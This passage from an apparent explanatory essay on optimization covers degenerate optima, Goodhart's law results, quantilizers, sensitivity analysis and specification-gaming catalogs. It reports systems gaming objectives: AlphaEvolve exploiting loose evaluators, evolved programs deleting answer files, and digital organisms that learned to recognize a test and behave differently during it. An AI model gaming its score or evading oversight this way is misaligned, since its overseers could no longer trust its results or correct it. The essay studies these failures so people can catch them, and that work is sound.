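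Mark Kritzman replied in 2006 that the charge was hype, and gave two examples. Michaud answered in *Comment on: Kritzman* (2019) by simulating them. In the example with eight countries' stock markets, he simulated 60-month histories, optimized a portfolio for each, and scored the results against the original inputs. For the least risk-averse investor, a portfolio optimized with the correct inputs scored 4.6 and an equal split scored 4.5, but the portfolios optimized from simulated histories averaged 3.4. For the most risk-averse investor, the three scores were 0.9, 0.1 and −2.0. In the other example, with four assets that differed much more, optimizing scored about the same as the equal split.

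Michaud runs a company that sells a rival method, so he had a reason to want this result. Still, it fits Smith and Winkler's account, in which the optimizer's curse is worst when the options are hard to tell apart. With eight similar markets, the optimizer could gain only 0.1 points over an equal split for the first investor, and it lost more than a point by fitting noise.

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and pulling the noisiest estimates hardest. If suppliers' true costs vary around $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation, the caterer should treat an estimate of $80 as $90. Ben-Haim notes that it is hard to know where the prior expectations come from. For the vinegar, a language model's general knowledge would be enough to supply them.

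### Banning one extreme

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, named two related worries. An unforeseen maximum is a bad option that scores higher than the good option the objective's author had in mind. Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that for most objectives anyone would write down, the highest-scoring option will be a weird extreme of this kind. In his standard example, someone tells an AI to produce smiles, hoping it will make people happy. Smaller faces leave room for more of them, so the maximum is an enormous number of microscopic smiley faces.

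The maximum is abnormal because the count of smiles goes up as the faces shrink. Ambiguity alone wouldn't produce this result, since a random interpretation of "smiles" might well be a normal one.

Experts can also miss degenerate optima. At a 2009 conference, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize how much better it gets at compressing its observations, which he thought would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could score higher by building devices that encrypt very regular data with secret keys and then reveal the keys. Each key would make apparent noise highly compressible without anyone learning anything.

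Yudkowsky expects that the natural response, banning the bad option and rerunning the optimizer, will often produce a new maximum much like the old one. In one of his thought experiments, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. When its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to carry the water. Similarly, molasses replaced bran in Dantzig's optimized diet.

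Part of this is provable for linear programs. If a new limit rules out every old optimum, each new optimum must sit exactly on that limit. If one didn't, you could move a little way from it in a straight line toward an old optimum, improving the score without breaking any constraint, so it wouldn't be optimal. For example, if every optimal diet contains more than three bouillon cubes a day and the user caps them at three, any new optimal diet will contain exactly three.

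The corner theorem, the loss of ignored attributes and the selection of errors apply even to a spreadsheet with a solver, but Yudkowsky's examples concern far more capable agents. A spreadsheet's options are fixed in advance. Dantzig had some 500 foods and could have capped every one, and he could read each menu before anyone cooked it. A capable agent can come up with options that nobody listed, such as building more machines, and may act before anyone has seen the plan. Yudkowsky's claim that most simple bans will fail is a hypothesis about such agents.

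*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes the worry about capable agents. It considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. It gives a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences the objective must contain for the result to be safe. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to identify a single safe outcome. The other is 1/p, where p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about an outcome it aims at, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where this average is highest.

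If most outcomes are usually out of reach, p is tiny. The designer then has to describe a huge number of safe outcomes so that at least one is available. In the paper's example of an AI that writes and runs an electricity provider's software, a single outcome could take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is plainly false of human preferences. An extended version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and according to the paper, the number needed can still be huge.

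In Stigler's diet problem, by contrast, practically any diet is attainable, so p is close to 1, and the bound requires little more than the information needed to identify one acceptable diet. Marklund and colleagues' result therefore gives no reason to think ordinary optimization requests are hopeless. It also helps explain why Dantzig's method of patching the problem, though tedious, had a chance of working.

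### When more optimization hurts

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Recent mathematical work has tried to determine when this is true. The stated score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is what the user really wants and ξ is the error. We can represent harder optimization by considering only solutions whose score exceeds some threshold m, then raising m and seeing what happens to G.

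*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimizing a measure further serves the intended goal depends critically on how common very large errors in the measure are. Errors can have light tails, like adult height, where nobody is ten times taller than average, or heavy tails, like personal wealth, where a few people have thousands of times the average. When errors have heavy tails, a very high score is more likely to reflect a very large error than a very good solution, so optimizing further can be useless or even harmful.

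El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the error was unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and worked through two cases. In the first, goal and error both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal grows in proportion to it:

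average G ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of score adds about 0.8 points of what the user wants, so the user should keep optimizing. But the correlation between score and goal falls toward zero among the solutions above the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. Testing the objective by checking whether the score still predicts quality among the best solutions would wrongly suggest that it had failed.

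In their other case, the errors have a heavy tail, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The average goal then shrinks to zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a larger k means a lighter tail. With k = 3, doubling the threshold m cuts the average goal to a quarter. The goal shrinks faster when the tail is lighter, so predicting the damage requires knowing where the errors occur as well as how large they are.

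The vinegar error looks like this harmful kind. If a table leaves out a food's water content, the food's calculated dry weight is too high by the weight of the water. That error is largest for the foods with the most water, which are the least filling by Dantzig's measure. Ordinary measurement errors of a few percent, spread evenly over all foods, would be closer to the benign case.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can tell in advance where optimization becomes harmful, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on it. The theorems cover only a few families of distributions, so calling the harmful case a default is a judgment rather than a proven result. Their argument is also about training AI systems, where the true goal can't be written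 as a formula. Someone reading a shopping list can't write out their true goal either, but they can usually recognize a bad list.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information about the designer's preferences, however small, there is an objective containing that much information which, when optimized to some limited degree, does better than acting without any information. The theorem establishes that such a combination exists but gives no method for finding it.

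### Settling for less than the best

If the trouble comes from maximizing the score, perhaps an AI shouldn't return the exact optimum. The oldest version of this idea is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any solution that is good enough. Stigler, for example, could have asked for any adequate diet under $60 a year.

The bean diet costs less than $60, so it still qualifies. A solver also has to return one diet, and the simplex method would return a corner of the feasible region. The budget adds one constraint to the nine nutrients, so that diet would have at most ten foods and could be just as strange. Yudkowsky raises the same problem for capable agents. If any step optimizes something, even the disk space it uses, that step can bring the extremes back. Satisficing gives up some of the score without guaranteeing anything in return. It does leave room to choose,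 because a solution that scores slightly worse may be much better in other ways. That choice needs a criterion other than the score.

Robust optimization deals with errors in the data. The user specifies a range for each uncertain number, and the solver looks for the solution whose worst result within those ranges is best. Ben-Haim describes a variant that combines this with satisficing. The user sets a minimum acceptable result, and the method picks the option whose estimate can be furthest off before the result falls below it:

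robustness = (estimate − minimum acceptable result) / margin of error

In the coin example, suppose the box labeled 60 has a margin of 20 and the reliable box labeled 50 has a margin of 1. If the user needs at least 45 coins, the first box has a robustness of 15/20, or 0.75, and the second has a robustness of 5, so the method picks the reliable box. If the user needs 55, the method picks the box labeled 60 because only that box could meet the requirement.

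The method lowers the score whenever the original estimates were right, and it protects only against errors that someone thought to allow for. If Dantzig had allowed every figure in his table to be wrong by 10%, vinegar's water content would still have been zero, because 10% of zero is zero. No range around the existing numbers would have limited the bouillon cubes either, because the model had no upper limit on salt.

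A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and limits how unusual the answer can be. It starts from a base distribution of things people might ordinarily do, such as the dinners they cook. It ranks these by the stated score, keeps the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), and picks one of those at random.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, states the guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of drawing from the base distribution. This holds because keeping only the top fraction q makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose one ordinary dinner in 10,000 would make someone seriously ill, and the score ranks every such dinner near the top. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of them at most once in 1,000 dinners, and with q = 0.01 at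 most once in 100. As q approaches zero, the method approaches exact optimization and the guarantee disappears. But a quantilizer would never serve 500 gallons of vinegar, because the base distribution includes only dinners that people have cooked.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. *When to use quantilization*, a blog post on the theory, explains the guarantee's assumption that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. If people's ordinary dinners contain too much salt, a quantilizer can make the problem up to 1/q times worse. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. If a quantilizer picks one bad dinner in 1,000, the chance of at least one bad dinner in a year is about 31%, compared with 4% for someone who copies ordinary dinners.

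Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilization is the right choice. If a solution can be far worse than its score suggests but not far better, no other strategy has a better guarantee. If it can be far better but only somewhat worse, either exact optimization or imitating people has the best guarantee. If there's no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

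Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using records of people playing. In all three, a system that maximized the flawed score did badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers did better. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation in one game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments support avoiding the exact optimum of a flawed score more than they support quantilizing.

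A quantilizer is less likely than an exact optimizer to find an original solution. With a base distribution of antennas that engineers ordinarily design, it would almost certainly not have produced NASA's bent wire. It would have been no use to Stigler either, because he wanted the minimum cost of an adequate diet, and a typical diet from the cheapest tenth would have cost more than that.

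## What catalogs of gamed specifications teach

Theorems about exact optimization explain why omitted considerations tend to suffer, but we need real cases to learn which ones people omit in practice. AI researchers have collected many cases of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its author intended.

### The main catalogs

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of gamed specifications in April 2018 with 30 examples and a form for submitting more. She accepts only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor or surprising. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counted about 60 examples and discussed their causes. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Most involve video games, simulated creatures or robots.

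*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers stories from a single field, digital evolution, in which a program typically makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. The organizers asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories. Some are about scores that rewarded the wrong thing or bugs that evolution exploited. In others, evolution produced solutions that were better than the experimenters thought possible or that resembled ones found in nature.

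### What the objectives left out

In 2017, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a fuller objective would also require the block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The first requirement is easy to forget because people picture a stacked block the right way up.

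The table gives five more cases from the two catalogs.

| Objective | Result | What the objective left out |
|---|---|---|
| A robot vacuum should go fast without triggering its bumpers | It drove backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back | Collisions at the back |
| A sorting program's output should be in order | It always returned an empty list | The output should contain the original numbers |
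| A program should stay within a limit on processor time | It slept forever | The program should finish |
| A player should avoid losing at Tetris | It paused the game indefinitely | The game should continue |
| A lens system should perform as well as possible | It scored twice as well as earlier designs, with one lens over 20 meters thick | The lenses should be a practical size |

The researchers would have agreed immediately to all the missing requirements, which is probably why nobody wrote them down.

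Adding the missing requirement doesn't always work the first time. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground, and the best scores rose nearly tenfold. These creatures had a heavy head on a long pole, and instead of jumping, they toppled headfirst and kicked the foot of the pole into the air. Neither score measured whether the height came from a jump, so a tall body was still the easiest way to do well.

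### Scores that mathematicians wrote

More recent cases involve language models working on objectives that experts wrote because they wanted the answers. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs that search for mathematical objects. The user supplies an evaluator, code that scores each result, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The team included Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, and still wrote some evaluators with loopholes.

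A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. One problem was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large graph can contain, given its share of all possible edges. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, which is a curve. To see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover the curve, the team had it produce 100 graphs and plotted each one's share of triangles against its share of edges. The evaluator joined neighboring points on the plot with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better.

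AlphaEvolve got a smaller area than the one under the true curve, which should have been impossible. The true curve shows the minimum share of possible triangles for each share of possible edges. It bulges upward between its corners, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. For example, a graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, while one with two-thirds must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between those two points, the straight line is at 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

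The team fixed this with a provable bound. Removing edges never creates triangles, and adding a share d of the edges raises the minimum share of triangles by at most 3d. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to its right. The area below all these lines can't be smaller than the area below the true curve. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct answer.

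The team noticed the mistake because it already knew the best possible score. On an unsolved problem, the same result might have looked like a new record. AlphaEvolve was also poorly placed to warn anyone because, to make the task harder, the team had told it only to find 100 lists of numbers, not what they were for.

Another problem is whether there is a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. In a blog post, *math discovery at scale*, Tao recalls that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's code, and that the first checker for this problem was too loose about which distances counted as equal. A search can exploit that by placing some corners very close together. Georgiev and colleagues' final score divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so tiny sides made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found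 polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three more problems, leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns AlphaEvolve's users that if the objective adds up several scores, the system may raise one of them and ignore the rest. If the objective subtracts a penalty for breaking a rule, breaking it may still raise the total score. For instance, if a delivery planner deducts one point for each late parcel, but each late delivery saves three points of fuel, the system will favor late deliveries. The guide suggests a much larger penalty and a plain statement that solutions which break the rule are invalid regardless of score.

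The guide also suggests hiding the scoring code from the language model. This makes cheating harder, but it also prevents the model from spotting a mistake in the score and telling the user.

### Unintended readings of Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. A conjecture has no score to maximize, but an AI can still answer its literal wording and miss what Erdős meant.

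*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of an AI agent on the 700 problems that the Erdős Problems website listed as open. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős intended. The other 50, or 79% of the technically correct answers, relied on a reading he hadn't intended, and many of these were trivial.

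Most of the 50 don't count as analogues of a degenerate optimum because the problem was ambiguity. According to Feng and colleagues, the usual cause was a technical term with several valid meanings, and nobody had told the agent which conventions the website used. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out, which is closer to Dantzig's missing limit on salt.

Problem 124 is an example of an omission. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, without which the problem followed from a known result. Aristotle solved this easier version in hours. The computer check couldn't reveal the omission because the proof was correct for the statement as written. When Nguyễn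 (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked a forum of Lean users whether the result was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone should first confirm that the statement was right.

Problem 124 had an easy solution, which suggested that something was wrong with the problem, but Problem 75 had no such warning sign. Feng and colleagues' agent correctly answered what seemed a substantial question about infinite graphs. Outside experts then discovered that the website had accurately copied a flawed statement from one of Erdős's papers. He had stated the problem correctly in two others.

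The choice of reading can even reverse the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI agent's work on part of Problem 741, which uses the word "density" without specifying which kind. The agent disproved the statement for one kind of density and proved it for another, and a third version remains open. An AI that didn't mention which reading it had picked could truthfully report either that the conjecture was true or that it was false.

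For their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the version of each unclear problem that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest one. An AI can sometimes do the same with help. Tao reported in January 2026 that, after people gave feedback on an initial attempt, AI had solved Problem 728 in the spirit of the question as the website's community had reconstructed it.

### Gaming a trainer and serving a user

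Most catalog entries come from training or evolution, where the score shapes the system. The Lego arm learned from its reward and had no description of what the researchers wanted. A language model answering a user can read the request, and it isn't necessarily trained on the user's score.

Systems under selection can also evolve to evade oversight. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves during it. Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria eventually had to track the copying rates of whole family lines. A different remedy is needed for a solver that returns 500 gallons of vinegar, because it isn't hiding anything. Its user needs to learn what the objective left out.

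Some cases fall between the two. One evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and because of how the researchers had written the test, every program then got a perfect score. A rough way to classify such cases is to imagine the user working out the score by hand. The user would still find that the red block's bottom face is high and that an empty list has nothing out of order, but would also find that the programs that scored perfectly after the deletion didn't match the correct answers. A user's AI that found the deletion trick should not use it, because the trick doesn't solve even the stated problem.

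The training cases are relevant to ordinary requests because they show how people write objectives. Someone writing an objective for a spreadsheet, like someone writing a reward for a robot, leaves out things that seem too obvious to mention. But how often trained systems find loopholes is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests have bad optima.

### Questions to ask before answering

The cases suggest four questions that an AI can ask about an objective before it hands over the optimum:

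1. Does doing nothing score well?
2. Can the measurement be changed more cheaply than the thing it measures?
3. Which quantities that the user didn't mention go to zero or to their limits?
4. Is the result much better, or the problem much easier, than people expected?

The first question catches the paused Tetris game and the sleeping program. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a boat earned points for hitting targets along a racecourse, and it circled the same targets instead of finishing the race. The first question would not catch this, because doing nothing would have earned the boat no points.

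The AI can catch the flipped block by asking the second question, since turning a block over is easier than stacking it. To answer that question, the AI has to consider the measurement and the goal separately and look for actions that affect only the measurement.

The third question is the most mechanical. The AI lists quantities that describe the solution but don't appear in the objective, and checks their values at the optimum. A thickness of 20 meters would stand out in a list of lens dimensions. A distance of zero between atoms would stand out in another case from Lehman and colleagues, in which a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point.

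The fourth question would have flagged Krcah's tenfold improvement and the impossible area under the triangle curve, but it also flags real breakthroughs. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which surprised experts and was pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum but admit they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. A surprisingly good score is therefore a reason to look for an explanation before reporting the result.

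### Trying the questions on a new request

Suppose a toy shop owner asks in November for a plan that maximizes the bank balance on December 31. The account holds $45,000, and ordinary trading would raise it to $60,000.

Doing nothing leaves $45,000, so the objective passes the first test. It fails the second because the owner can draw $50,000 from the shop's credit line on the last day of the year. The draw costs almost nothing and raises the balance by more than three times what the shop would earn in those weeks.

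Asking the third question reveals two more problems. The plan takes debts to their limit, leaving $15,000 of suppliers' bills unpaid until January, and runs down the stock, saving another $20,000 by not replacing toys as they sell. The final balance of $145,000 should also make the AI suspicious on the fourth question. The owner is no richer than under ordinary trading, with $85,000 more in the bank but $65,000 more in debts and $20,000 less in stock.

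A better objective might be the bank balance plus the cost of the stock, minus all debts. None of the three tricks improves that number. But the AI should ask the questions again, because the new optimum may involve cancelling repairs and advertising that cost money in December and pay off in spring.

The questions identify possible problems, and which of them matter depends on the owner's circumstances. If the shop is closing for good on December 31, running down the stock is sensible, but the loan is still pointless because the owner has to pay it back.

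### What the catalogs can't measure

No catalog of gamed objectives records how many objectives caused no trouble. Nobody fills in Krakovna's form to report that a scheduling program produced a good schedule, so 62 entries could represent a common problem or a rare one. Mathematics has the opposite gap, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as "a numerator without a denominator". Tao has complained that people announce AI's successes in the field but not its failures.

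Feng and colleagues do give a denominator, but the rate depends heavily on which one we use. The 50 unintended solutions were 79% of the correct answers but only 7% of the 700 problems. Flawed or misread statements are often easier to solve, so they make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the whole list. For example, suppose that 5% of 1,000 statements are flawed, and that an AI solves 60% of the flawed ones and 2% of the rest. It solves 30 flawed problems and 19 sound ones, so flawed problems make up 61% of its successes. We can't infer much from either the 79% or the 7% about requests to plan a route or a budget, since most of those have ordinary solutions.

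The collections also favor failures that make good stories. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" selection. People have spent decades retelling the story of an optimized diet that included gallons of vinegar, but they don't retell stories about cheap diets that are slightly short of copper. An AI that learned about degenerate optima only from catalogs might become good at spotting absurd answers but remain poor at spotting harmful ones that are less obvious.

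Hindsight makes the failures look easier to foresee than they were. Lehman and colleagues warn that a one-sentence explanation can make an experimenter's surprise seem foolish. The same caution applies to the four questions above, which come from cases whose answers were already known. They would have caught the flipped block, but nobody thought to ask them until someone had seen a block flipped.

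## What sensitivity analysis reveals and misses

Past failures suggest what to look for in an optimum. An AI with a solver can also run a sensitivity analysis, changing a number or limit in the problem slightly to see how the best solution responds. For a linear program, the solver produces much of this analysis along with the answer.

### Shadow prices

A constraint's shadow price is how much the best score changes when we tighten or loosen the constraint by one unit. The NEOS Guide works through a small diet problem in which the menu must supply 2,000 to 2,250 calories and at least 5,000 units of vitamin A, with at most ten servings of each food.

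| | Corn | Milk | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per serving | $0.18 | $0.23 | $0.05 |
| Calories per serving | 72 | 121 | 65 |
| Vitamin A per serving | 107 | 500 | 0 |
| Servings in the cheapest menu | 1.94 | 10 | 10 |

The cheapest menu costs $3.15 and supplies exactly 2,000 calories. Milk and bread are at their caps, so any further calories have to come from corn at a quarter of a cent each, which is the shadow price of the calorie minimum. Lowering the minimum to 1,999 and solving again confirms this price, as the cost falls to $3.1475. The vitamin A minimum has a shadow price of zero because the menu supplies 5,208 units, and a slightly different minimum wouldn't change the menu.

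The caps have shadow prices too. An eleventh serving of bread would cost 5 cents and replace 16.25 cents' worth of corn, saving 11.25 cents. An eleventh serving of milk would save 7.25 cents. But shadow prices are reliable only for small changes. Raising both caps to eleven would save less than 16 cents, not the predicted 18.5, because the menu runs out of corn to replace.

An implausible shadow price can expose a mistake in the data. Dantzig's data gave vinegar at most three calories a gallon. If his calorie cap limited the vinegar, raising it by one calorie would have added at least a third of a gallon, or nearly three pounds of supposedly solid food, whereas a calorie's worth of dry bran weighs about half a gram.

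### An unanswered phone

A help-desk manager has 40 staff hours a week and asks for the plan that closes the most tickets. An hour on email closes 5 tickets and an hour on the phone closes 4. If e and p are the hours spent on each, the problem is:

maximize 5e + 4p

subject to e + p ≤ 40, e ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0

The optimum gives email all 40 hours, which closes 200 tickets, and nobody answers the phone.

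The reduced cost of an unused option is how much the score worsens for each unit of it that we force into the plan. An hour on the phone closes 4 tickets but replaces an hour of email that would have closed 5, so its reduced cost is one ticket. Staffing the phone for two hours every weekday, or 10 hours a week, would close 10 fewer tickets, 5% of the total.

Coefficient ranging measures how much a coefficient in the objective can change before a different plan becomes optimal. Here the phone rate would have to rise 25%, from 4 to 5, or the email rate fall 20%. Zhang and colleagues describe the general case, in which each corner of the feasible set is optimal for a cone of cost vectors, and the reduced costs determine how far the actual costs are from the edges of that cone. An error in the costs doesn't change the decision if the true costs are in the same cone.

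The email plan is stable by this measure, because it would still be optimal for the stated problem if the manager's phone rate were wrong by a fifth. But the measure only tests the manager's numbers, and a plan can be optimal for a wide range of numbers and still be one the manager would never accept.

The ranging result and the loss from covering the phones both come from a gap of one ticket an hour. The ranging result is that gap divided by the phone rate, which is 25%. The loss from covering the phones is the tickets lost divided by the total, so it depends on how many hours move to the phones. Moving all of them loses 20% of the tickets, and moving a quarter of them loses 5%.

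An AI that reported only the ranging result would reassure the manager about a plan that ignores every caller. It would be more useful to point out that nobody answers the phone, and that two hours of cover a day would lower the total from 200 tickets to 190. The manager could act on that warning immediately and would lose little by doing so. If answering the phone closed only one ticket an hour, the same cover would lower the total by 40, and the manager would have a harder choice.

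### Plans that score almost as well

The near-optimal set contains every feasible solution whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, define it for problems that minimize a linear cost. If the constraints are Ax ≤ b, the cost is cᵀx, the lowest possible cost is ν\* and the margin is ε, the near-optimal solutions are:

X(ε) = {x : Ax ≤ b and cᵀx ≤ (1 + ε)ν\*}

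When higher scores are better, the second condition becomes a score of at least (1 − ε) times the best. With a margin of 5%, the help desk's near-optimal set is every plan that uses at most 40 hours and closes at least 190 tickets. On a graph of email hours against phone hours, this set is a triangle. One corner is the optimum, another has 30 hours of email and 10 of phone, and the third has 38 hours of email, no phone hours and two hours left over.

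| Margin | Fewest tickets allowed | Most phone hours possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 |
| 1% | 198 | 2 |
| 5% | 190 | 10 |
| 10% | 180 | 20 |
| 20% | 160 | 40 |

A margin set as a percentage of the best score can mislead. Hajikazemi and Steinke assume that the lowest cost is positive, and a 5% margin would be useless to a business whose best possible profit is zero. A constant in the score can also distort the margin. If the manager's total included 1,000 tickets that a chatbot closes regardless of staffing, 5% of the best score would be 60 tickets, and the near-optimal set would include abandoning email. It is safer to measure the margin against the part of the score that the user's decision can affect.

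### Modeling to generate alternatives

The near-optimal set of a large problem is too big to read through, so a user needs a few solutions that differ from one another. *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, a 1979 paper by Downey Brill, points out that because models omit important elements, the best plan may be inferior according to the model. Adding more objectives doesn't solve this, since a plan can score worse than another on every modeled objective and still be better overall.

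Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, describe a method for finding such plans called Hop, Skip and Jump. An earlier report, *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (Chang, Brill and Hopkins, 1981), sets out the steps:

1. Solve the original problem.
2. Choose an acceptable increase in cost and add it as a constraint.
3. List the variables that are above zero in the solution, and minimize their sum instead of the cost.
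4. Add any newly used variables to the list and repeat, until no new ones appear.

The third step moves the solution away from whatever the optimum relied on. On the help-desk problem with a margin of 5%, the first solution uses only email, so the next run minimizes email hours and finds a plan with 30 hours of email and 10 of phone. The list now includes both channels, so the run after that minimizes total hours and finds the plan with 38 hours of email, the last of the triangle's three corners.

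Chang and colleagues tried the method on a regional sewage problem with 15 sources of wastewater, 12 possible sites for treatment plants and 15 possible pipe routes. The cheapest plan cost $1.917 million a year and used six plants and nine pipes. When they allowed the cost to rise by up to 10%, they found a plan for $2.076 million with nine plants and seven pipes. Six of those pipes followed routes that the cheapest plan didn't use, and the seventh carried wastewater in the opposite direction. A third plan, for $2.108 million, had eleven plants and only four pipes. The model left out politics and the environment, but residents would surely see these as three different proposals.

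The method adds variables together, so its results depend on their units. If a diet problem measured flour in grams and beans in kilograms, the third step would count a reduction in flour about a thousand times more than an equal reduction in beans. An AI should first put the variables on a common scale, or directly choose which quantities to vary.

### How much energy plans can vary

Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, searched a model of Europe's electricity system directly for near-optimal plans. For each of several groups of investments, such as all onshore wind turbines, they found the smallest and largest total possible within a given margin of the lowest cost. Because the problem is linear, some near-optimal plan exists for every total between those two extremes.

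The cheapest fully renewable system cost €246 billion a year and got about 55% of its electricity from offshore wind, 24% from onshore wind and 16% from solar. Small increases in cost allowed very different systems:

| Extra cost | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Onshore wind can change by about 200 GW in either direction, or offshore wind by about 150 GW |
| 1% | A third less solar capacity |
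| 4% | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | No offshore wind |
| 10% | No solar |

A government facing opposition to onshore turbines would want to know that it could avoid them all for 4% extra cost. But not all of these options can be combined. Even at 10% extra cost, the system needed more than 500 GW of wind power, two-thirds of the amount in the cheapest plan, so it couldn't drop both onshore and offshore wind. It also always needed some hydrogen storage and some new transmission lines.

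A wide range of near-optimal plans doesn't always offer many useful alternatives. In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) looked for investment plans for an industrial energy system in Germany that would stay within a chosen margin of the lowest cost in every scenario of future prices. The best plan cost at most 2.2% more than the minimum in each scenario. With a margin of 3.5%, the possible amounts of each technology already varied about 60% as much as with a margin of 10%. But much of this variation was surplus equipment, which the plans added without replacing anything and then hardly used. Similarly, someone with 5% more to spend on Stigler's diet could buy extra beans and never eat them. An AI should leave such alternatives out.

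Failing to find an alternative also doesn't show that none exists. *ORACLE* (2025) notes that methods for generating alternatives rarely guarantee that they have covered the near-optimal set. It bounds the set between an inner shape, built from solutions already found, and an outer shape that the set can't extend beyond, then narrows the gap to a chosen tolerance. One step of that method slowed as the shapes grew more complicated, taking over eight hours by the 94th round on a European electricity model. Hajikazemi and Steinke's version never needed more than seven seconds for that step in 247 rounds. To tell a user "no plan within 5% avoids this", an AI needs an outer bound of this kind or an exact minimum for the quantity in question.

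### Tiny errors that break a plan

Coefficient ranging deals with errors in the objective. Errors in the constraints can be worse, because they can make the plan unworkable. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) solved 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard library of test problems, with a commercial solver. They then changed the uncertain numbers in the constraints at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether each original solution still satisfied the constraints.

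The library doesn't record which numbers are uncertain, so they had to guess. They treated simple values like 1 or 3/4 as exact, along with everything in the equality constraints. A coefficient such as 8.598819 probably came from a measurement, so they assumed it was accurate to only three or four digits.

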